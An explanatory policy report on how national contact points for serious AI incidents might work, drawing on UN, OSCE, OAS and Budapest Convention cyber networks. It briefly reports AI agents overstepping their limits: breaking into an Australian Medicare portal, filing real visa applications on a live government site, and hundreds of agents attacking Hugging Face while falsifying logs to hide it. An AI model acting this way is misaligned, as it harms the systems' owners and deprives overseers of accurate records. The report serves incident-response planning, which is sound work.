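# National contact points for serious AI incidents: could they work, and what have similar arrangements achieved?

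## What is a national contact point for AI incidents?

A national contact point is an office or official that a state names in advance so that other states know whom to reach when something goes wrong. States have such contacts for cyberattacks, nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. The shared list of contacts, together with the rules for updating, testing and using it, is called a roster, though the UN calls it a directory. Contact points for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) are still mostly a proposal.

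A hypothetical case shows the purpose of a national contact point. A company in state A is testing an AI agent, a model that can browse the web and run code by itself. On a Saturday night, while searching for data that would help with its task, the agent gets into the network of a hospital in state B, and the hospital's pharmacy system goes down. Technicians at the hospital can see traffic coming from a data centre in A, but they cannot tell whether it comes from a criminal, A's intelligence service or a piece of software that nobody is steering. An official in B's health ministry wants to call someone in A who can find the source and get it switched off, but does not know whom to call. A's embassy has a duty officer, who has never seen a model's logs. The company has only a press office and a web form for outside enquiries, and A's police will not open a file until Monday.

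Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gave nearly the same example to Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. He expects the United States and China to focus on events that badly hurt people or economies, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close.

A milder version has already happened. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the episode by 12 August. At 2.42 am eastern Australian time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later,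 in a daily sweep of the inbox. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, so the delay seems to have done little harm, but it would have done much more if a pharmacy system had been down.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice. It is less clear which body OpenAI should have notified. There were at least four reasonable candidates in Australia: the agency that ran the portal, the signals intelligence directorate, the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute.

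### Reporting, notification and response

Reporting means that a company tells an authority about an incident, usually because a law requires it. Notification means that a state tells another state, or an international body, that an incident has happened. Response is the work of containing the incident and repairing the damage. In the hospital case, the company reports to a regulator in A, and A's contact point notifies B. The hospital's technicians, B's computer emergency team and the company's engineers carry out the response. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was a report in this sense, but an unusual one, because it crossed a border and went directly to the agency that the agent had broken into.

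In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the AI policy think tank IAPS, Karson and Koh use "notification" for messages between the two governments. They avoid "reporting" because it sounds like something a regulator demands, and they want the channel to be voluntary.

Notification still depends on reporting. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and could then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The American system was still being designed in the autumn of 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a White House task force assigned a Pentagon official to design a process for companies to flag incidents. Even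 where reporting rules existed, the public learned of recent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, victims and the AI companies' own announcements rather than through those rules, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

Karson and Koh concede that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they still want to start building the channel now, because it will take time and the risks are growing quickly. The hospital case supports them because the victim notices the problem first. B tells A that something from A's territory is in B's hospital and asks A to find out what it is. A's contact point can take that call even if the company has reported nothing, but it then needs to know whom to call at the company, and someone there has to answer.

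### Where the idea came from

Diplomats had already faced the same problem in cyber security. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013), experts from fifteen states, including the United States, China and Russia, warned of "mistaken attribution and unintended escalation". Criminals and proxies can hide their identity by using other people's computers, so a government may blame the wrong state and retaliate against it. The experts asked states to consider exchanging information on national points of contact for crisis management. They also wanted more exchange between national computer emergency response teams (CERTs), the technical units that handle a country's security incidents.

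Two years later, a group from twenty states went further in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), recommending contacts "at the policy and technical levels" for serious incidents and a directory of those contacts. Both groups classed the idea as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step between states that lowers the risk of misreading each other. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces such measures to the Cold War and describes their spread from military to civilian matters. The UN directory opened in May 2024, eleven years after the first recommendation.

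A UN working group on cyber security concluded, in a text available on the Cyber Policy Portal, that naming a national contact is itself a confidence-building measure. This view has some merit, because a state that names an office has at least had to decide which ministry is responsible for the problem. Australia had evidently not decided this for AI agents by September 2026. But the standard is very low, since a state can meet it by filling in a form.

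Proposals for AI borrow from this history. Karson and Koh say they drew on precedents from nuclear weapons and public health as well as cyber. The private sector's role does not carry over neatly. The 2013 experts wrote that states must lead and that cooperation "would benefit from the appropriate participation of the private sector", which makes sense when companies are mostly victims or helpers. But when an AI agent misbehaves, the company that runs it may hold the logs, the model and the only means of stopping it.

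### Who sits at the desk

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but left much about it undecided. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investment fund founder Stephen Wu identified two open questions, what counts as an incident and "who sits at each end". The second matters because a contact can only do what their office allows. Dominioni records that some states in the UN talks on the cyber directory distinguished diplomatic, legal and technical contacts. For AI, it makes sense to split legal contacts into police and regulators, because they have quite different powers.

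A diplomatic contact sits in a foreign ministry and speaks for the government. This person usually cannot read a log file, but may ask for an explanation, pass a message up to a minister and, with instructions, give an assurance that the state is not attacking anyone. That assurance can be the most valuable part of the exchange. The Straits Times quoted the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

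In cyber cases, the technical contact is normally someone at the national CERT. They can exchange network addresses and samples of malicious code with a counterpart and advise on what to block, but it is not their job to explain the government's intentions. For AI incidents, the contact could instead be at the state's AI safety institute, whose staff know models rather than networks. The CERT and the institute do not automatically talk to each other. On the ninth day of the Medicare affair, a minister's aide asked the security chief of Services Australia whether he had brought in the AI Safety Institute. According to Information Age, he had not, because his team had been handling the breach as a cyber incident.

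Police contacts may open an investigation, secure evidence and ask a foreign force to preserve data. The United Nations experts of 2013 wanted closer police cooperation partly because an unsolved crime can look like a hostile act by a state. Police contacts are poorly suited to incidents caused by AI agents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that the main US computer crime statute requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation, and that there is no clear culprit when a system acts by itself. Australia's task force was nonetheless considering whether a criminal offence had occurred. The theft of a model, or a gang's use of one, is more ordinary police work.

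The newest type is the regulatory contact, the office to which companies report. It may have legal power over them that a diplomat or a CERT lacks. The clearest example is the EU's AI Office, which received a report from OpenAI after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. However, a regulator's first duty is to enforce its own jurisdiction's law, and confidentiality rules may stop it from sharing what it learns with a foreign government.

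No single office covers the hospital case, so designers tend to pair two. Karson and Koh suggest that the US State Department lead with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that deals most directly with AI developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. They include the second body in each pair for its technical knowledge, which they say the Chinese ministry lacks.

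### Hotlines and databases are different things

A hotline is a direct line between two governments for use in a crisis. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a telephone line between the White House and the Kremlin for major cyber incidents, according to the Arms Control Association's *The UN Takes a Big Step Forward on Cybersecurity*. The people at each end of a hotline can rehearse together and get to know each other, and a call can reach a head of government quickly. Each line serves only one pair of states, so connecting all 193 UN members would take 18,528 lines, whereas a roster needs only 193 entries. But because a roster takes so little to set up, a caller may never have spoken to the person listed.

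A public incident database records incidents but does not put its users in touch with anyone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that documents harm from AI to give policymakers evidence. The official in state B could search it later for similar cases. Databases can still help a roster indirectly, because their incidents are already sorted into types. Karson and Koh recommend drawing on the OECD's reporting framework and the separate AI Incident Database to design a standard notification form.

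### What makes an AI incident serious

A serious AI incident can be roughly defined as an event in which an AI system's failure, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens grave harm. Each law sets its own threshold. Karson and Koh set a rather high one, counting only events that endanger life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually degrades.

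Real events illustrate some of the types, though mostly at low stakes. As an example of malfunction, Hoefer describes a test in which an Anthropic model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The same kind of mistake on a live hospital prescribing system would be serious. Misuse means that a person uses a working system to cause harm, for instance to help build a biological weapon. Theft of a model means copying its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computers can then run. Karson and Koh worry that criminals or terrorists could steal the weights of a leading model and let them spread. Loss of control means that a system acts outside the limits its operators set and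 they fail to notice or to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face is an example. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, citing Reuters.

The line between malfunction and loss of control is blurry, and the visa case could fall into either category. A harder problem is that engineers and governments measure seriousness differently. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact, and under Karson and Koh's definition it would not count as an incident. Yet within days of learning of the breach, Albanese conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive and answered questions about it at the UN General Assembly, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

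Views also differ on whether to include deliberate attacks. Karson and Koh would send clearly hostile acts by states to other channels, so that accusations do not clog this one. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, speaking to VOA, counted deliberate attacks using AI as one of two main categories, alongside research accidents. Excluding hostile acts is probably the better rule for what the two governments discuss afterwards. But it cannot be a rule for who may call, because in the first hours the official in state B does not know which kind of event this is and is calling to find out.

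### Four tests

Whether a contact point is useful depends on four questions. These correspond closely to the weaknesses in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience that Karson and Koh find in existing lines between Washington and Beijing.

A national contact point has to be reachable. If a message waits 36 hours in a public inbox, the contact point has failed, however well it responds afterwards. This is the easiest requirement to check, and the UN's disarmament office does so with a ping test, an email that asks every contact in the cyber directory to confirm receipt within 24 hours.

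A contact point may not know the facts of an incident. Services Australia took until 15 September, five days after the email, to confirm that the weakness in its portal was real, even though it controlled the portal. A contact point in state A would start with less access. Unless it can see the company's records, it can only repeat what the company tells it, and the Hugging Face agents' tampering suggests that even the records may need checking.

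A national contact point with no power to act can still work well if it can quickly reach someone who has that power, whether a regulator or the company's head of security. Services Australia took the portal offline on the day it confirmed the weakness because it controlled the portal, but it could not switch off the model. Karson and Koh want their channel to carry only communication, with no enforceable commitments, which makes it easier for rivals to accept.

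The Medicare affair doesn't show whether countries would use a contact point when relations are bad, since Australia and the United States are allies and the agent belonged to a company that wanted to keep doing business in Australia. The invented case left out how A and B get along. If they are rivals, B's health official may need permission to call, and A's duty officer may need permission to answer.

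## How does the UN directory of cyber contact points work, and what has it achieved?

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) maintains the UN's cyber directory, formally called the Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory. Joining is voluntary and open to any state. Dominioni records that the directory opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. By July 2026 it had contacts from 125 states, according to Russia, which claims credit for the initiative.

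The official in state B whose hospital pharmacy went down could use the UN directory today, because an intrusion by an AI agent is still a cyber incident. The directory is therefore the closest existing thing to a global roster for AI incidents, and its first two years show how much work remains after governments agree on a list. UNODA has tested the contacts and run exercises with them, and states have sent each other real requests, but there seems to be no documented case in which such a request ended an incident or settled a suspicion.

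### What older directories taught

The UN had existing directories to draw on. In *Operationalizing a Directory of Points of Contact for Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Dominioni (2023) examined ten of them, from the contacts under the treaty on cluster munitions to Interpol's cybercrime desks. He combined desk research with ten interviews with experts and practitioners between March and June 2022, then sent all UN members a survey of 20 questions, which 41 states had answered by March 2023.

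The interviewees' most common complaint was that contact details went out of date. They also described states that lacked the staff or political will to set up a contact, and contacts who stayed silent for long periods. Some offices had no handover policy, so officials who left took their knowledge of the job with them. Some states gave the job to a junior employee or a low-ranking agency. A few secretariats had received changes of address from unknown senders, which is worrying because anyone who can alter an entry can intercept the next urgent message.

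Most of the study's advice follows directly from these complaints. To keep entries current, it recommends that the secretariat send scheduled reminders, preferably to an address other than the contact's own in case that one no longer works, and check suspicious changes with the foreign ministry. It also advises states to list an office rather than a person, because people go on holiday, fall ill and change jobs. It recommends regular ping tests and exercises to keep contacts alert, training from the secretariat, and a founding document that spells out what a contact must do at home and, if possible, in which languages. All this takes staff. The older directories had on average two people looking after the list, usually alongside other duties.

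The survey is weaker evidence than the interviews. Neither the United States nor China answered it, and only three African states did. Of the 41 respondents, 39 thought a global directory important, which is not very surprising, since governments with no interest in one had little reason to respond. The study also did not assess whether the ten directories were effective, and it found that secretariats often had no data on whether members used them. It therefore provides good advice on maintaining a directory, from people who have done it, but little evidence on whether a well-maintained directory helps in a crisis.

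### From nomination to request

On 8 January 2024, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) invited every state to nominate contacts for the directory. Each government can list a diplomatic contact and a technical one, and it decides which offices to name. Germany named its Federal Foreign Office and its cybersecurity agency, which is roughly what the directory's designers intended.

On 23 July 2026, Russia's delegate told a UN meeting that some states had listed organisations or individuals with no authority for technical cooperation in the directory, instead of their national response teams, and that these contacts could not guarantee round-the-clock cover. The remarks appear in the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript that is not an official record.

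None of the ten older directories told members where in government to put the contact, and the UN would probably have lost members if it had tried. But letting members choose can delay the caller. If country A has listed the international office of its telecoms ministry, country B's message reaches someone who must first find out who in A handles such matters.

B must then find A's entry. Dominioni notes that in February 2023 the chair of the UN talks proposed a password-protected website, with states requesting logins from UNODA through their missions in New York. A health ministry is unlikely to have a login. On a Saturday night, the official must first reach B's own contact, probably at the foreign ministry or the national CERT, and convince them that the matter is worth raising with A. UNODA's ping tests do not cover that call, which may take up much of the night.

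Before writing, B also has to decide whether the directory is the right channel. Britain's position, recorded in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), is that a state may use either the directory or the existing links between CERTs, whichever seems more helpful. The state may also decide that the directory is inappropriate when the activity is clearly part of a deliberate campaign by another state. This rule is sensible for clear cases, but the hospital case is not clear, and sending A a short question would take B little effort.

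States have not agreed on a template for that question. In July 2024 they asked the UN secretariat to develop an optional communication template for contacts, and UNODA circulated an example in March 2025. According to Russia, negotiators then ran out of time to discuss it properly before adopting their final report that summer. Dominioni lists the template among the unfinished business. He also lists mandatory templates among the proposals that failed because states found them too intrusive, so a mandatory version has little chance.

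The disagreements over the form are mostly practical. Russia thinks UNODA's draft could work between diplomats but that technical contacts need precise technical data, and it has its own drafts. Thailand wants to add fields for urgency and confidentiality. In the same United Nations transcript, Côte d'Ivoire warned against any procedure that slows the exchange down. In the hospital case, A's technicians would need network addresses, times and a description of the traffic, and B may have only half of that on the first night. A very short first message, followed by a technical annex, would probably suit all three governments.

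The directory supplies little more than contact details, so B should expect to look A up in it and then get in touch by some other means. In July 2026, Cameroon asked for the directory to grow, over time, into a tool for secure communication and consultation between contacts. During the earlier negotiations, some states had raised concerns about adding a platform for sharing information in real time.

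### Acknowledgement and reply

A's contact may answer immediately, on Monday or never, because nothing in the arrangement obliges a state to reply. Some members want replies to remain voluntary. Germany told the July meeting that confidence-building measures should stay clear of "the field of expectations, or even obligations", and Australia warned against "creating unreasonable expectations of response". Their concerns are reasonable, because a government with three cyber specialists cannot promise the same service as one with three thousand, and a strict duty to answer would keep small states out.

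If A does not reply, B cannot tell why. A's contact may have left the job, may be working on the problem without having written back, or may have orders not to respond. If the contact has left, B should try another route. If the silence is deliberate, B's ambassador should probably ask for a meeting. A one-line acknowledgement would remove most of this uncertainty and commit A to very little. Making such an acknowledgement customary seems more realistic than making a full reply compulsory.

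A full reply is also harder because A's contact depends on the company for the facts, and the directory lists only governments. Dominioni reports that states including China and the United States were cautious about proposals for dedicated private-sector contacts.

### Who has joined

Growth from 92 to 125 states in a little over two years is decent for a voluntary scheme, but about a third of the UN's 193 members have not joined. Two states can use the directory to contact each other only if both have joined, so it covers just 7,750 of the 18,528 possible pairs of states, or 42 per cent, up from 23 per cent on the opening day. This calculation assumes that every participant is a UN member and gives all pairs equal weight. For AI incidents, the absence of one state with a large AI industry would matter more than the absence of twenty states without one.

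Russia did not name the states that remain outside the directory. Kiribati said it was still completing its participation, although the UN's automatic transcript says "Guinea-Bissau" at this point in Kiribati's speech, evidently a mishearing. The Pacific Islands Forum, a regional group of mostly small island states, asked for continued help for states that have not yet completed their nominations. Tuvalu, one of its members, was still laying the groundwork for a national CERT, and a state in that position may want to join but have nobody suitable to list.

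The directory's membership crosses political divides. Russia, Germany, Israel and Cuba have all described taking part in some way. The directory can therefore give a government an official contact in a country where it may have no informal technical contacts. The published evidence on whether these official contacts respond is poor.

### Ping tests and exercises

UNODA sent the first ping test, with a 24-hour deadline, in June 2024, a few weeks after the directory opened. The final report of the UN talks, adopted in July 2025, calls for such tests to continue regularly, along with simulation exercises. UNODA ran the first simulation exercise in March 2025 with UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms.

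Dominioni's detailed history of the directory gives no figures for how many contacts answered, how fast they did so, or how the exercise went. Governments seem to lack these figures too. In July 2026 the Dominican Republic asked for the response metrics to be shared, because they would show the real state of the directory and each member's commitment. Russia, which comes to the subject from a quite different position, also wanted UNODA to notify states of the ping results, to deal with what it called "dead contacts".

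UNODA could share the test results with the directory's members only. Publishing a list of unresponsive states would embarrass governments that joined voluntarily and can leave, and it might show attackers where nobody is watching. If the results were shared privately, members would know before an emergency that a state's technical contact had missed the last three tests, and could go straight to its diplomatic contact.

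Even if every contact answered a ping test, that would show only that the addresses work and that somebody reads the mail within a day. It would not show that the reader can interpret a log, wake a minister or get a machine disconnected, and 24 hours is a long time for a hospital without a pharmacy system. The Dominican Republic said it had learned from other directories the difference between a contact named on paper and one who can respond at any hour of the year.

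Exercises come closer to real conditions. Côte d'Ivoire wants the UN to hold them regularly and to include national response teams and other relevant authorities alongside the listed contacts. This seems the right design, since most of the delay in the hospital case would arise inside governments rather than between them. The directory has had one known exercise so far, and outsiders cannot tell whether it exposed any weaknesses.

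When delegates first proposed ping tests and simulations, early in the 2021–2025 talks, most states did not take up the idea. The proposals gained more support once the directory existed and supporters could present them as maintenance. Dominioni concludes from this that it helps to secure one narrow agreement before expanding a negotiation. The approach worked, but it meant that governments agreed to have a directory well before they agreed on how to make it reliable.

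### Real messages

In a real use of the directory, one government sends another a request because of an actual or suspected incident. Two delegations described such requests in July 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, and neither was happy with the outcome.

Germany had received identical messages from a state it did not name. Its cybersecurity agency confirmed receipt and recommended that the sender involve a second authority, which could deal with the substance. The sender ignored the replies and kept sending the same requests. Germany had already reported the matter a year earlier and now said the sender was not using the directory responsibly or sincerely.

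Russia made the opposite complaint, saying that certain governments ignored its requests for political reasons and that the same governments made unsubstantiated accusations about cyberattacks. It did not name them either. The two complaints may be about the same correspondence, but the statements don't confirm this.

In the German case, the address was correct, and somebody read the message, acknowledged it and gave advice. The exchange broke down only after that reply. Outsiders cannot tell whether the advice was helpful or a polite refusal, or whether the sender wanted assistance or a record of having asked. A ping test would not have caught any of this. Giving each request a reference number and a visible status, as company help desks do, would at least show where it had stalled.

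Germany may not have been the only recipient. The Pacific Islands Forum asked states to use the network proportionately and with regard for small administrations. Kiribati explained that the small team that defends its networks also has to handle every message. Australia cautioned against overwhelming contacts with requests, and South Korea against using the directory for anything other than its intended purpose. None of them described a particular message, so the size of the problem is unclear, but so many delegations would probably not have warned about a purely theoretical abuse.

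Tonga credited established relationships with partners for the rapid assistance it received after a cyberattack on its health system in 2025, and for the eventual joint public attribution of the attack with Australia and New Zealand. It strongly supports the directory but did not say that the directory played any part in that response. The Dominican Republic had drawn a similar conclusion from an earlier ransomware crisis in its region, in which direct technical cooperation between two governments was key. It said that measures such as contact lists had helped by creating enough trust for the affected state to accept outside help quickly, but described them as tools of preventive diplomacy, not necessarily of real-time response.

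If that is right, the directory's main benefit may come before any incident, when officials meet, train and learn who does what. This benefit is hard to measure, though what can be measured still should be. But a shortage of dramatic rescues does not prove that the directory has failed, especially when it is two years old.

### The argument over what the directory is for

The UN's new Global Mechanism, a permanent forum on cyber security, now oversees the directory. The Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, according to Digital Watch's *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* (2026). Almost all delegates praised the directory, but they disagreed about how much to expect from it.

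Argentina argued that success would depend on more than periodic ping tests, because states also need enough confidence in the channel to use it when circumstances require. But that confidence comes largely from having used a channel and received a sensible answer. Argentina proposed more voluntary exercises and exchanges of experience, which would let officials deal with each other a little before a serious incident. Tonga credited the same kind of prior contact for its own good fortune.

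Vanuatu made the more basic objection that the same handful of its officials must operate the UN directory, a separate 24-hour network under the UN cybercrime convention, the links between CERTs and various regional arrangements. It asked for clear guidance on which channel serves which purpose, and for the same contacts across channels where a country's structure allows it. It said that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used". For Vanuatu, a separate AI roster would probably mean another inbox for the same people to monitor, and adding a box marked "AI" to the existing form might serve it better.

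Ireland wants states to use the directory to complement existing channels, and is open to developing it further as they learn from its use. Germany and the Netherlands took similar positions, and the EU called it a tool for when a state has no other means of contact. This is sensible for well-connected governments, whose technicians should not have to go through a UN list to reach foreign colleagues they already know.

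However, if well-connected states use other channels for routine matters, the directory will carry mostly awkward messages between strangers or rivals. Its contacts will then get little practice and will first deal with each other when something has gone wrong. The Dutch delegate said that the directory adds most where lines of contact were previously unavailable or unclear. By that standard, its members should judge it on the exchanges most likely to go wrong, and should rehearse those most.

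Russia proposed the most detailed programme. It would first finish the standard template, with proper technical data for the technical contacts. It would also report ping results to states, hold in-person meetings of the contacts (which the 2025 final report already envisages), and have them practise working together through a Russian capacity-building initiative. Russia also wants the Global Mechanism to give the directory its own agenda item or set up an ad hoc group on it, with every state taking part and decisions made by consensus.

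Several of these ideas are good individually, and some overlap with what Thailand or the Dominican Republic asked for. The resistance probably has more to do with what Russia thinks the directory is for. Its delegate presented professional contacts between specialists as an alternative to publicly blaming other states for cyberattacks, a practice Russia calls unsubstantiated. The British delegate said the directory does not alter a state's right to blame another state publicly. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian association NAMIB, reported that Russia also pressed for legally binding agreements on information security at the same session. A government has reason to keep the directory's rules loose if it suspects the template is a first step towards a treaty, or fears that its own requests will later count against a public accusation.

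This is unfortunate because B's hospital would benefit from a template whoever proposed it. States could separate the two questions fairly easily by agreeing on the form of a message and the sharing of test results, and adding a sentence that use of the directory has no bearing on public attribution. Russia might reject that sentence, but its response would show whether it cares more about how well the directory works or about the accusations.

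The next chance comes on 7–11 December 2026, when the Mechanism's thematic groups meet, according to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Global Mechanism on ICTs for International Security* (2026). Several delegations hope to use these smaller meetings to put the agreed measures into practice. A cross-regional group of sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and Singapore, is preparing a paper for the meetings on how regional organisations have made such measures work. Argentina expects the thematic groups to send recommendations back to the plenary for negotiation. Because the plenary meets only once a year, an agreed template is unlikely before the middle of 2027, three years after states asked for one.

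## What have regional, police and technical networks achieved in cyber cases?

The UN directory is only two years old, so older networks offer better evidence of results. Foreign ministries keep regional contact lists, police forces run desks where they promise to answer at any hour, and computer emergency teams (CERTs) call colleagues abroad. The police desks have the clearest record of regular use, mostly for the modest task of making sure that a company does not delete certain data. There is hardly any record of the diplomatic lists being used. An example for the technical teams is Tonga, where foreign partners helped quickly after an attack on the health system.

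### Regional diplomatic contacts

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) is a security forum of 57 states, including the United States, Russia and all EU members. Its members adopted eleven cyber confidence-building measures in 2013 and five more in 2016, according to the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*. Under the eighth measure, each state names a contact point for cyber matters and may also list the national bodies that manage incidents.

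Under the measure, whose text is available on the Cyber Policy Portal, states should update their contact details once a year and report changes within 30 days. A telephone number on the list can therefore be out of date for a month even if the government complies.

Some OSCE contacts deal with policy and others with technical matters, as in the UN directory. From 2019 to 2023 the Dutch foreign ministry coordinated a project to make the OSCE list useful both in a crisis and for everyday cooperation, as described in Cybil Portal's *OSCE CBM8 Crisis Prevention and Communications Network*.

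The OSCE now holds a yearly meeting for the contacts and arranges study visits and online sessions with experts. It also runs regular communication checks, its version of a ping test. Unlike the UN directory, the OSCE's list comes with a dedicated messaging platform, the OSCE Communication Network. The contacts discussed developing it further at a recent OSCE meeting. If states A and B in the hospital case both belonged to the OSCE, B's official could use a shared system to write to a counterpart they may have met.

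A would still be free to ignore the message. All 57 states made a political commitment to the measures, but the measures are not legally binding, and being on the list gives a contact no power over a company. Response rates for the communication checks, the most obvious test of the network, are hard to find.

The OSCE reports that in 2020, 98 per cent of its states had implemented at least one of the 16 measures, which it defines as actively using the measure. But a state could presumably qualify by sharing its cyber strategy, without ever contacting anyone about an incident.

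The Organization of American States (OAS) has a similar arrangement, with even less public evidence of what it has achieved. Uruguay told the United Nations meeting in July 2026 that since 2018 it has named technical contacts within the OAS and kept them up to date. It also exchanges technical indicators and good practice through a network of the region's CERTs. Indicators are traces of an attack, such as a malicious network address, that another team can search for or block. Uruguay also stressed dialogue with companies, because they run much of the critical infrastructure. It gave no count of messages and described no incident that the contacts had helped to resolve. At the same meeting, Argentina praised the OAS group and the cybersecurity working group of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, but also gave no figures.

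Regional lists may still suit difficult relationships better than their sparse record suggests. Regional organisations are valuable, according to *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study by the European think tank interface, because their members often include neighbours with strained relations as well as friends. Those neighbours at least meet every year. The missing response rates would help to show whether they also answer each other's urgent messages.

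### How police ask each other to save data

The Budapest Convention is a treaty on cybercrime that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in 2001. Many states outside Europe have joined. Article 35 requires each party to name a contact point available 24 hours a day, seven days a week.

The contact helps with investigations of computer crime, or with collecting electronic evidence of any other crime. *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention*, a guide from Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, lists giving technical advice and preserving data among the contact's tasks. Depending on domestic law, the contact may carry out these tasks itself or help another authority do them.

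By November 2025, 81 parties had contact points, and 13 of them had more than one. The Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) counts 68 in police forces, 19 in prosecution services, and three each in security services, justice ministries and cybersecurity bodies. A call to this network will therefore usually reach a police officer, who may be experienced with warrants but know very little about AI models.

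The typical request is a response to how slowly evidence crosses borders. Suppose the police in B open a criminal investigation into the attack on the hospital. They want the AI company's logs, but those are in A, where B's police have no authority. The normal route is a mutual legal assistance request, a formal application from one state's justice authorities to another's. This takes months, and the company may overwrite its logs in the meantime.

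So B's contact first sends A's contact a preservation request that identifies the data and the crime under investigation. The Council of Europe supplies a template with translations. If A's law allows it, A's contact orders the company to keep the data. Otherwise, it finds an authority that can. The company then saves the logs, but nobody in B can read them yet.

B must follow up with a formal request for disclosure. In Chile, where the contact point sits in the public prosecutor's office, a preservation order lasts 90 days and can be extended by at most one month, according to the Council of Europe's *2024 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2024). If A had the same rule, B would have about four months to submit its request.

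This works because keeping the data and handing it over are separate steps. A gives up very little by agreeing to keep the data, since no information leaves the country, and it can still refuse to hand the data over. The Convention's provision on disclosure covers data stored "by means of a computer system", which seems broad enough to include an AI developer's logs, even though police usually want records from telephone and internet companies.

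But saving the logs would not stop the agent or restart the pharmacy system. If the agent had written false entries, as the Hugging Face agents did, the order would preserve those too. And the network exists for criminal matters, so the police in A may hesitate if nobody appears to have intended the intrusion.

### What the Budapest record shows

The Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2024) concluded that members use the network mainly for urgent cooperation, particularly requests to preserve data.

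The best figures on volume come from France. According to the Council of Europe's record of a meeting of the network, French representatives said their contact point sent 241 requests in 2021 and received 115, almost one a day in total. It sent 101 of those requests to the United States, perhaps because so many large internet companies are there. The representatives described the contact point as one of the fastest channels available.

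Other members report good experiences but give little detail. Chile told the Council of Europe that it received very quick replies through the network, although it did not send many requests. In May 2024, Spain asked the Philippines for subscriber information (details that identify an account holder) in an investigation of online child sexual abuse. The Philippine authorities supplied it "in due time", according to the summary of the 2024 meeting. Both accounts come from participants at friendly meetings of practitioners, who are unlikely to present their worst cases there.

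Unusually, the network has also published a test result. On 7 June 2023 its managers checked whether the contacts were available and their email addresses worked. The Council of Europe reported in 2024 that more than 90 per cent of the parties answered within 24 hours, and all of them within 30 hours. This shows that a network of dozens of states can keep its contact details working. The result is less reassuring for a hospital, because a desk that is supposed to be staffed round the clock should answer much faster. The summary does not include the median response time or the number of parties that replied within the first hour.

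The process becomes much slower once B wants to read the data. The committee of states that oversees the Convention assessed legal assistance using replies from 36 parties and three observer states. Its report, the Council of Europe's *The mutual legal assistance provisions of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2014), found that states normally took six to 24 months to answer a request. Investigators often gave up. Some parties had few cases. Japan sent one such request in 2013 and received eleven. Turkey sent 364 in 2012, and the United States reported sending and receiving "hundreds". Most states could not supply statistics.

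Police officers preferred to contact each other informally, and the committee estimated that they did so ten to fifty times as often as their governments used formal legal assistance. But courts often cannot accept what police obtain this way. That might matter less for an AI incident, because the official in B wants to know what is in the hospital's network long before any trial is considered.

The states complained mostly about routine problems. Requests arrived incomplete or too broad, or ignored the receiving country's legal requirements. Translations took time and money and were often poor. The committee also found the contact points' role in legal assistance "too limited". Only about half of them could send or receive formal requests, and some of those could do no more than forward them. In some countries, a contact point that had arranged for data to be saved never learned whether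 a formal request followed.

The committee recommended that parties always confirm receipt of a request and, if asked, tell the sender what they had done. Ten years later, the moderator of the 2024 meeting was still urging members to acknowledge requests promptly. Even a legal duty to be available does not seem to ensure a brief acknowledgement, which would also help users of the UN directory.

The assessment also covers Article 26 of the Convention, which lets a state send another state unrequested information that might help with a criminal investigation. The sender can insist on confidentiality, and a recipient that accepts this condition is bound by it. In the terms used for AI incidents, this is a notification that gives the sender some legal protection.

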